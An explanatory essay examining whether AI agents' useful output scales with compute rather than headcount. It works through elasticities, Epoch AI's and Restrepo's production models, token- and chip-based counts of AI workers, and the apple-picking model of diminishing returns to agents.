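# Whether the output of AI agents scales with compute rather than headcount, and how to test it

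## What it would mean for labour to scale with compute

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Firms give agents a growing share of the work that employees do at a computer, above all programming. A firm with enough chips can get more agent labour by running more copies of a model it already has, whereas getting more human labour requires hiring and training people. Some forecasters conclude that the supply of labour will come to follow the supply of chips, and that a firm's output will depend less and less on how many people it employs.

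The research group Epoch AI points out that, across a whole economy, the human population cannot double in a year but the stock of AI chips can. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. The contrast is weaker for a single firm, because it can hire from other firms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, slightly faster than its computing bill grew in that one year. The growth rates of chips and staff therefore settle little by themselves. The harder question is how much each extra chip or person adds to the work completed.

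### Compute, tokens, access and permissions

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or dollars. Training compute is what a developer uses to make a model, and inference compute is what the developer or its customers use to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Copying is therefore cheap. The developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as its chips will support.

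AI laboratories also spend compute on experiments, such as trial training runs that never lead to a product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this experimental compute as a separate input from the compute that runs agents. An agent doing AI research uses both, because it needs compute to run and more for the experiments it launches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, therefore recommends counting all the costs of a piece of work, including experiments.

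Models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Many models also produce intermediate reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer but still use compute. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens an agent may use on one task.

Tokens and running time measure how much an agent has run, not what it has achieved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, even if the attempt fails. Output is useful work completed to a stated standard, such as a software fix that passes review.

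"Labour" can mean either the time agents spend working or the useful work they produce, so the two are easily confused. Twice the chips can run twice as many copies of the same model for the same number of hours, so agent-workdays double almost automatically. Cunningham and colleagues build this into their measure of effective AI labour, which multiplies the quantity of inference compute by an adjustment for the model's quality. There is little dispute about this increase in agent-workdays, but there is about whether the useful work doubles too.

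Whether agents' output scales with compute depends partly on their access and permissions. Access means the models, data and computer systems that an agent and its user can reach. Permissions cover what the agent may do without a person approving it first. An agent with access to a firm's payment system, for example, may still lack permission to send a payment. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats unequal access to agents as a possible source of unequal power and opportunity. Access is also an everyday problem in the companies that the consultancy Bain describes in *The future of opex in the agent economy*, where every new data source needs a new approval and staff are not sure who is in charge.

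Buying chips does not change any of this, and access to models can change while the stock of chips stays the same. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, in the reinforcement-learning (training by trial and reward) runs that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, and the total barely changed. Tracking only total compute would have missed a large change in what researchers could do with it.

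### The claim as two elasticities

Economists describe how strongly output responds to an input with an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in output that a 1% change in one input causes, with the other inputs fixed. At an elasticity of 1, output rises in proportion to the input. At 0 it does not respond at all. The claim that labour scales with compute rather than headcount is a claim about two of these numbers:

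- the elasticity of output to compute, with staff fixed, is close to 1;
- the elasticity of output to staff, with compute fixed, is close to 0.

In both cases the models, access and permissions stay as they are. Headcount includes the people who direct and check agents, as well as those who do the work by hand.

Output can scale with compute and still scale with headcount. Imagine a software firm with 100 engineers, each of whom has a long backlog of jobs for agents. If the firm doubles its chips, it completes twice as much work. If it doubles its engineers instead, output rises by 40%, because more people spot more valuable jobs and catch more mistakes. The owner therefore still has a reason to hire. Evidence that output scales with compute is not enough to support a forecast that headcount will stop mattering, because that forecast also requires that output not scale with headcount.

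One standard model links output's elasticity to compute and its elasticity to staff by assumption. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models AI research with a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output depends on computing capital raised to the power α times labour raised to the power 1 − α. Those powers are the two elasticities. Because the formula requires them to add up to one, an elasticity to compute of 0.9 forces an elasticity to staff of 0.1, whatever the data from firms would show. The paper still treats people as necessary, observing that up to now capital "must be employed by labor".

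To estimate both elasticities, someone has to vary staff and compute separately, or at least imagine doing so. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. They mean compute for experiments, but the same questions work for agents. If doubling either input alone would add little but doubling both would add a great deal, people and compute are complements, and each elasticity depends on how much of the other input the firm already has. A firm short of reviewers might show a low elasticity to compute and a high one to staff, then the reverse after a year of hiring.

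### Output per compute doubling

With everything except compute fixed, the simplest relationship is

Y = A·C^e

where Y is output, C is compute and e is the elasticity of output to compute. A stands for everything else that affects output, including the quality of the model, the staff, and their access and permissions. If compute doubles, output becomes A·(2C)^e, which is 2^e times what it was. That factor, 2^e, is the output per compute doubling. A cancels out, so one can compare a small firm with a large one.

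| Elasticity e | Gain from one doubling of compute | Compute needed to double output | Output after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100% | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.5 | +41% | 4 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | +15% | 32 times | 4 times |

A 15% gain from doubling the chips may still be worth paying for if chips are cheap and the work is valuable, but it falls far short of a workforce that grows with the chip supply. At an elasticity of 0.2, ten doublings increase the firm's compute roughly a thousandfold but its output only fourfold.

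The formula uses the same e however much compute the firm has. METR points out that this is right only if returns follow a power law. Many results on giving models more compute at the time of use look log-linear instead, meaning that each doubling adds the same amount rather than the same percentage, and in some domains there may be no consistent pattern. If an agent system completes 20 jobs, then 24 after one doubling and 28 after the next, the gains are 20% and then 17%, and they keep shrinking with each further doubling. An elasticity measured over one range of compute therefore can't be assumed to hold outside it.

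A also changes over time, as developers find ways to do the same work with fewer operations. Tadepalli likens these efficiency gains to population growth because they raise the number of automated workers that a fixed stock of chips can support. If a firm's compute and output both double in a year when its models also improve, its true elasticity could be well below 1.

### Four ways to spend a doubling

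The most obvious way for a firm to use twice the compute is to run more separate jobs. Epoch AI assumes that doubling inference compute in this way doubles output, since twice as many copies of a model should produce twice as much. This is reasonable when there are plenty of independent jobs of equal value, such as a large stack of invoices. It is less reasonable once the firm has given agents its most valuable jobs and the next ones are worth less. Usage figures do not always show which situation a firm is in. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest users at the company ask Codex, its coding agent, for many hours of agent work in a single day, but that total could come from many jobs or from a few long ones.

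A firm can also put more compute into each job, by letting the agent reason for longer or by running several attempts and keeping the best. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that when performance relies on more inference compute per copy, fewer copies can run at once. If each job takes ten times the compute, the same chips can handle a tenth as many jobs. The returns also look different from those of running more jobs, since MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. METR warns that scores taken at points along one long run may not match scores from separate runs with different budgets, because the size of the budget can affect how an agent, or a person, approaches the work.

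When more agents work on one job, they get in each other's way, as people in teams do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* observes that doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. Much depends on how well the available technology lets a field use a lot of effort at once. Tadepalli's model of AI research represents duplicated effort with a parameter that behaves much like e. At a value of 0.5, doubling the research effort would raise the rate of progress by 41%.

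Finally, the extra chips can be used to train a better model, which for some tasks may be the only use that helps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that further reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. The usual models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and if it is wrong for students, it may well be wrong for copies of a weak model.

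Unlike the other three uses, better training changes the model. Its gains appear as a higher A and are not counted in the output per compute doubling, which holds the model fixed. Training does take chips, so those gains can be credited to compute, but anyone who does so is estimating a different elasticity.

The answer may differ for each of the four. The same firm might get close to +100% from running more separate jobs and +15% from putting more agents on a single job. A test that raises the token budget on a fixed set of tasks measures returns to effort per job, so it provides little evidence about a firm with a thousand tasks waiting.

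### Three positions

Some forecasters expect output to grow at least as fast as compute, because a developer can train a model once and run it many times. Estimates of how many workers today's chips could stand in for already reach the millions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory would begin growing from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

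Others hold that returns to agents fall off quickly. Cunningham (2026) writes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, so extra spending soon stops helping. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that can reach only the lower branches of a tree, so a second run adds much less than the first.

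The remaining view is that people, access and permissions limit output, however many agents the chips could run. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If people keep doing this work, the elasticity of output to staff remains well above zero, and extra compute raises output only as far as people can direct the agents, check their work and give them access to the systems they need.

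## The case that output rises in step with compute, or faster

Labour limits economic growth because the number of people rises slowly however much a society invests. Proponents argue that AI labour will instead grow with the supply of chips. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, Epoch AI argues, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today, and so could the economy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the result as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

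Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate. Even at that rate, capacity would be nearly a hundred times larger after five years, while the world's population would be about 4% larger.

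The other half of the argument is that AI models can be copied. Each new engineer needs years of education, and nobody can transfer one engineer's skill to another. A developer that improves a model improves every copy at once, so it can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Human economies also benefit from scale, through research. Doubling the people and machines would by itself double output, but the additional researchers also find better methods, so output more than doubles. Epoch AI points out that AI workers would benefit from both research and copying.

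### Epoch AI's production function

Epoch AI formalizes the argument in a short derivation. T is the compute used to train a model, I is the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) is the resulting output, such as lines of code of a certain quality or research on making chips. The derivation depends on two properties.

Linear scaling means that, for a given model, output rises in proportion to inference compute:

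f(T, I) = g(T)·I

Here g(T) is the output from one unit of inference compute, which depends on how much compute went into training.

The training–inference trade-off means that a developer can make up for less training by using more compute when the model runs. If it divides training compute by x, it must multiply inference compute by x^c to get the same output:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c)

A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference compute to compensate if c is 1, and about three times as much if c is 0.5. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty.

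Developers can trade training compute against inference compute in several ways. To rely more on inference, they can have a model write out its reasoning step by step, or draw many answers and keep one that passes a check. To save compute each time someone uses the model, they can use more of it up front, by training a small model for longer than would minimize training compute or by training it on the outputs of a stronger one.

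The formula follows in two lines. Choose x equal to T, so that the trade-off takes training compute down to a single unit:

f(T, I) = f(1, I·T^c)

Then apply linear scaling to the right-hand side:

f(1, I·T^c) = g(1)·I·T^c

Since g(1) is a fixed number, output is proportional to I·T^c. With better training, each job needs less inference compute, in proportion to 1/T^c. The number of jobs completed is the total inference compute, I, divided by the compute per job, so it is also proportional to I·T^c.

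A developer that doubles its chips can double both T and I, so its output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c). In Epoch AI's example, c is 1 and a model uses 10^26 operations for training and another 10^26 for inference. Doubling either amount doubles output, so doubling both produces four times the output with twice the total compute.

Almost every firm that uses agents buys access to a model that somebody else trained. Such a firm can double I but can't change T, so the formula gives it an elasticity of exactly 1. That number follows from the assumption of linear scaling, so the derivation provides no evidence for it. The derivation adds the extra gain a developer gets from also putting chips into training, which produces a better model.

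The extra gain also depends on linear scaling. Suppose that output rises with inference compute raised to a power e, where Epoch AI has e equal to 1. The same steps then give output proportional to (I·T^c)^e, and doubling all compute multiplies output by 2^(e(1+c)). With c at 1, the results are:

| Elasticity e of output to inference compute | Output after doubling inference compute only | Output after doubling training and inference compute |
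|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |

A developer that doubles all its compute gets exactly twice the output if e is 0.5, and much less than twice if e is 0.2. Output grows faster than compute only if e is above 1/(1+c), and the trade-off alone can't establish that.

### How far the trade-off stretches

Choosing x equal to T is an extreme use of the trade-off, because it replaces nearly all of a model's training compute with inference compute. Epoch AI says that in practice, more of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other over only a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), even when a developer combines several techniques.

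Epoch AI therefore gives a second version, in which the ratio of training to inference compute stays within fixed bounds. Suppose that the swap works as long as T is between a tenth of I and ten times I, and that c is 1. A developer starts with 10 units of training compute and 1 of inference. It swaps to 1 unit of training and 10 of inference, which leaves output unchanged. If it then cuts inference to 0.1 units, its output falls by a factor of 100 under linear scaling. It now has a tenth of each kind of compute it started with and a hundredth of the output. In reverse, the same steps give a hundred times the output for ten times the compute, and the ratio stays within its bounds throughout.

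The published proof contains a slip at this point but works once it is corrected. It sets the size of each step to the width of the bounds raised to the power 1+c, which in this example gives a step of 10,000, far too large to stay within the bounds. The power should be 1/(1+c), which gives the step of 10 used above.

Even within the bounds, increasing returns can't go on forever. A model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a token, and if output grew faster than compute indefinitely, the compute used per token would eventually fall below that minimum. Epoch AI concludes that returns increase for some number of doublings, until further training no longer makes the model better at the task. It does not estimate how many doublings remain for any particular kind of work.

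Epoch AI also holds prices fixed. If a developer's agents produce twice as many translations and the price falls by 30%, its revenue rises by only 40%, because the additional translations are worth less to the people who buy them. The assumption of fixed prices matters more for larger increases in output, and forecasts of AI labour involve increases of a hundredfold or more.

### Growth that feeds itself

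The derivation has its most dramatic consequence when the output is more chips. Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI workers make the chips they run on, chips never wear out, and the owners reinvest everything. A fraction q of the chips goes to training and the rest to inference. The stock of chips K and the training compute T then follow two equations:

dK/dt = (1 − q)·K·T^c

dT/dt = q·K

The chip stock K grows at a rate of (1 − q)·T^c, which rises as training compute T accumulates, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI writes informally that every doubling of K comes with a doubling of T and so raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^c, but the equations imply a smaller increase. In Epoch AI's example, where c is 1 and q is one half, K grows roughly with the square of T. After the first few doublings, each doubling of K therefore comes with about 1.4 times the training compute, and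 multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4 rather than 2. Growth still accelerates, though Epoch AI describes the assumptions as unrealistic.

An AI workforce might be able to grow without new chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems improve the software that AI runs on, which lets the same chips support more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. They estimate from historical data that if AI systems did all AI research, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. For simplicity, they ignore possible shortages of data and of compute for experiments, and they regard the evidence on both as unsettled.

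This loop supports the forecast of an enormous AI workforce, but it would work by raising the output of each chip. If it happened, a firm's output could rise tenfold with no change in its compute, and the elasticity of output to compute could have any value.

### Restrepo's economy of compute and labour

Epoch AI assumes that running more copies produces proportionally more. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gets to a similar proportion without assuming it, by asking what a whole economy looks like after computers become able to do every kind of work. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides work into a long list of types. People can do each type, and so can computers at some cost in compute. The quantity X of one type of work is

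X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If no amount of compute can replace a person at that job, α is infinite. Output depends on the quantities of all types of work together, and doubling all of them doubles output.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless the supply of bottleneck work also grows or that work becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo's examples include energy production, logistics and the advancement of science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising excessively.

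Now suppose that people alone did some of the bottleneck work while compute kept growing. The other kinds of work would become abundant, the human part would become scarce, and its price would rise until it paid to move compute into it. Restrepo proves that computers eventually take on all bottleneck work for this reason, although people may go on doing some of it alongside them. One hour of human work is then worth whatever compute it saves. If every type of work is a bottleneck, output becomes

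Y = A·(Q + the compute equivalent of all human labour)

where Q is now the economy's total compute and A is the output from one unit of it. Supplementary work that people keep adds a further term, which has an upper limit. Before this point, compute and labour can multiply each other, as they do in a Cobb–Douglas function. Afterwards they simply add.

In Restrepo's model, output rises in step with compute only in the long run, when compute has grown large relative to people. If an economy has 100 workers and each saves 10 units of compute, the workers together are equivalent to 1,000 units. When there are also 1,000 units of actual compute, doubling either the compute or the workers raises output by 50%. Once compute reaches 99,000 units, doubling it raises output by 99%, while doubling the workers adds 1%. The elasticity of output is then near 1 for compute and near 0 for staff, which matches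 the claim that labour scales with compute rather than headcount.

By the figures Restrepo cites, the long run is some way off. All the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18. At the low end of that range, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, about 80,000 times as many as the computers. If the formula above applied to the economy today, doubling all compute would raise output by about a thousandth of one percent. The effect could be much larger if replacing a worker takes much less compute than simulating a brain, as counts of AI workers suggest.

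Restrepo's result also requires α to become finite for every type of work, including physical and social work. For physical jobs, Restrepo reinterprets Q as a bundle of energy and computation that controls machines, so the result also depends on robots. For social jobs such as therapy, Restrepo assumes that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. Bottleneck work also includes decision making, national security and policing, so computers must be able to run an army and a police force, and be allowed to. Restrepo studies a competitive economy in which compute goes wherever it adds most to output, so a law that reserved one essential job for people would undo the result just as a technical barrier would. Output could then fall behind compute, or stop growing.

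Epoch AI finds that growth keeps accelerating, while Restrepo finds that output grows in step with compute. When Restrepo extends the model to scientific research, growth is exponential but steady, even with a shrinking population. The two results differ largely because of their assumptions about compute. Epoch AI assumes that AI workers make the chips and that more chips lead to better AI models. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and assumes that the efficiency of each type of automated work eventually levels off.

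### Counting AI workers by their tokens

Forecasters usually estimate the size of the AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company's chips can generate in a day by the number of tokens in a day of human work. In October 2025, Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, counting only tasks that models could already do.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways, from its computing capacity and from its usage. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so that capacity was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter as much again from software that called the models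 directly, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step is deciding how many tokens a day count as one worker. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is equal to a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubts. Also, if OpenAI switched to a model that used twice as many tokens for the same job at half the cost per token, the count of workers would double even though no more work got done.

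Epoch AI's alternative method starts from a set of METR software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a job that took a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined both methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, roughly a 750-fold range.

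Older estimates came from dividing a stock of compute by the processing power of a human brain. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's post describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is 70. The comparison also assumes that the brain works 24 hours a day and the office worker eight. If both work eight hours, the brain-based count rises to about 350,000 and the ratio falls to 20. Either way, Epoch AI's method implies that a worker's output takes much less compute than a brain simulation would, at least for the tasks in the count.

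Chan and colleagues apply the same division to AI research. They take 10^13 tokens a day for OpenAI and 5 × 10^5 tokens for a researcher's day, and get 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The figure for a researcher's day comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That average counts the tokens the models used, whether or not they achieved what an expert would have in the same time. Chan and colleagues therefore make their estimate conditional. It is the workforce that today's chips would support once AI systems reach expert level, if those systems cost about as much to run as today's.

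Both counts also assign all of OpenAI's inference compute to AI workers, though most of it was used to answer customers. A company that wanted 20 million AI researchers would have to shut down its products or build more data centres. OpenAI has been building more data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to inference. The extra chips alone would raise the median in the 2025 count from 7 million workers to about 13 million.

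AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed. Those copies would do as many hours of human-speed work as 50 million people. They may well achieve more than 50 million copies running at human speed, because each has fewer colleagues to coordinate with and can finish a long chain of steps in a fiftieth of the time.

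### Counting agents by their chips

The largest recent count, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), covers the whole industry. Li and Bye estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, from projected 2025 through 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that currently limits chip production. They then multiply that estimate by the number of agents one such chip can run at the same time, counting each continuously running session of a leading model as one agent.

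Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once. Each agent can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours a full-time employee works. Together the agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, which Li and Bye round to 140 to 700 million. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

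More efficient models raise these numbers further. Li and Bye find that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours a week as 8 billion full-time workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound. The choice of model therefore changes the size of the workforce by a factor of ten or more on the same chips.

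| Who counted | Chips | Calculation | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by human thinking speed | OpenAI, 2025 | 19 trillion tokens ÷ 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, by tokens per task | OpenAI, 2025 | 19 trillion tokens ÷ 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI, 2026 | 10 trillion tokens ÷ 500,000 | 20 million |
| Li and Bye, leading models | Industry, 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million agents × 4.2 | 140 to 720 million |
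| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Industry, 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion agents × 4.2 | 8 billion |

The number of agents per chip also changes as hardware improves. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia benchmark results in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, against 1.4 for the older H200. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity, counted in operations, grew 2.6-fold. A plot of agent hours against operations for that year would show an elasticity of about 1.6 because each operation came to support more agents, which could be mistaken for increasing returns to AI labour.

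### Whether the work is done well, and whether anyone wants it

All of these counts rise in exact proportion to the number of chips, because each divides a quantity of compute by a fixed amount per worker. They can't show that useful work rises in proportion, because they don't measure it. If the second million agents duplicated the work of the first million, the count would still be 2 million. Li and Bye set out to estimate how many agent hours are available, and the division is a sensible way to do that. They also note that the quality of agents' work varies.

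The benchmarks behind such figures don't check the agents' work either. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes one in which simulated agents go through recorded coding sessions, pausing for about a second where a real agent would wait for a tool. The testers increase the number of agents and record how many tokens the chips process and how quickly each agent gets its answers. These measurements are what a chip buyer needs, but they don't show whether the agents fixed the code.

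Direct tests of quality are less favorable to AI agents than the counts of digital workers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which researchers gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Agents could still be very useful on parts of a job, but "700 million workers" doesn't mean 700 million people whom a firm could hire and leave to work unsupervised. Epoch AI warned when it made its 2025 count that people could do many tasks that AI systems couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, and for those tasks the correct number of digital workers was zero.

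For the tasks that agents can do, the cost advantage over human workers is large enough to sustain demand for their work for some time. An hour of debugging by a software engineer might cost $50 to $100, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10. Jobs that were never worth an engineer's time become worth doing at that price. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. Demand for computing has also grown quickly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

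Li and Bye check whether demand on this scale is likely by estimating how much revenue the agents would bring in. They assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers and that prices for software access to the models stay as they are. If customers bought all the work on offer, the industry would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues have been growing about fivefold a year, faster than those of any company their size in history, and if that continues they will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Even then, customers would be buying between a fifth and two-fifths of the work on offer. For sales to match supply at today's prices, only 4% to 8% of the compute could go to paying customers. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will catch up or there will be a glut of agents.

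Falling prices could close the gap without leaving any agents idle. Prices would have to drop by 62% to 81% for $1 trillion to buy everything in the estimate. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023. At that rate, the drop would take 1.5 to 3 quarters. The best models may not follow that pattern, though. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects the price of access to them to rise as demand for tokens outruns supply, and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models.

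The reason for a price drop would matter as much as its size. Prices could fall because developers had found cheaper ways to run the same agents, in which case each agent could still be doing work as valuable as before. But if prices fell because customers had run out of good jobs for agents, the last hundred million agents would be doing work that hardly anyone needed, and doubling the chips again would add little output.

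## The case that returns to agents fall off quickly

AI agents have tended to beat people on small budgets and fall behind them on large ones. METR raises this as a puzzle, because if an agent improves a program more than a skilled engineer would for $1,000, it seems that a firm could spend another $1,000 on the agent and get the same gain again. If output rose in proportion to compute, as Epoch AI's derivation assumes, an agent that started ahead should stay ahead.

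### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to an apple-picking robot. Each apple is an improvement that someone could find, such as a change that makes a program run faster. People can reach all the apples, but slowly. The robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, so once it has cleared them, a second robot of the same height has almost nothing to pick.

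The share of apples still on the tree is

λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Picking slows down as the apples within reach run out, because each dollar finds a fixed fraction of those that remain.

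As an illustration, suppose that agents can reach a fifth of the apples and that a dollar spent on agents finds them 40 times as fast as a dollar spent on people. With spending in thousands of dollars, take λ as 0.2, r_A as 2 and r_H as 0.05. The shares picked are then:

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| $2,000 | 19.6% | 9.5% |
| $5,000 | 20.0% | 22.1% |
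| $10,000 | 20.0% | 39.3% |

Agents collect 17.3% of the apples with the first $1,000 spent on them and another 2.3% with the second. Two people at $1,000 each collect nearly twice as many as one. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but "two agents are not as good as two humans". The elasticity also depends on how much the firm already spends. Doubling the agent budget from $100 to $200 raises the number of apples picked by 82%, but doubling it from $1,000 to $2,000 adds only 14%.

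A firm should therefore spend on agents first and switch to people once a dollar spent on people finds more. In the model, the switch comes when spending on agents reaches

(1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H)]

which is about $1,140 in this example. The firm's total budget does not appear in the formula. Whether it has $10,000 or $10 million for this problem, it should spend $1,140 on agents and the rest on people. The agents' share of the work would have cost about $3,960 in human labour, so the firm saves roughly $2,800, however large the project is.

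In this model, progress comes in jumps. When a better AI model arrives, or engineers improve the harness (the software that gives an AI model its tools and keeps it working), agents clear the next few branches, and people then carry on at their old rate. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, partly because developers release new AI models so often. They also predict that an agent will do worse relative to people on a problem that other agents have already worked on. Earlier human work doesn't change how agents compare with people, because it leaves fewer apples for both.

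Growth could still be explosive if agents improve AI itself, because each round of improvements can make the next generation of agents more capable. Cunningham and Shetty express the condition in terms of an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Growth explodes if each doubling of the time horizon helps agents improve the next generation by more than one doubling.

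The stall follows from fixing λ below 1, much as Epoch AI's result follows from assuming linear scaling. There is good evidence that "low apples", or easy improvements, exist. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days, and the roughly 20 that worked cut the program's training time by around 11%. The evidence about where agents stop finding improvements is weaker. Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of an agent's value on such problems, about a week of professional work and about a month. They leave out the help that agents give to people and any shortage of compute for experiments.

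### Small spending and large value

If agents soon run out of useful things to do on a problem, firms will spend little on them even when their work is valuable. Cunningham derives how the two are related. Let V be the dollar value that a firm gets from spending E on agents. The firm wants V − E to be as large as possible, so it keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

V′(E) = 1

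The elasticity of value to spending is

e = V′(E)·E/V

At the best level of spending V′(E) equals 1, which leaves

e = E/V

The elasticity, e, is spending divided by value, so if e is 0.2, the agents' work is worth five times what it costs. If the price of compute is fixed, e is also the elasticity of value with respect to compute.

A firm that spends $100,000 on agents, with an elasticity of 0.2, and $1 million on staff, with an elasticity of 0.8, would get $500,000 of value from the agents and $1.25 million from the staff. Agents would then account for 9% of the spending and 29% of the value. Cunningham concludes that a firm's spending on agents is a poor guide to what their labour is worth. The derivation treats the value from agents and the value from staff as separate, so it does not cover agents that make the staff more productive.

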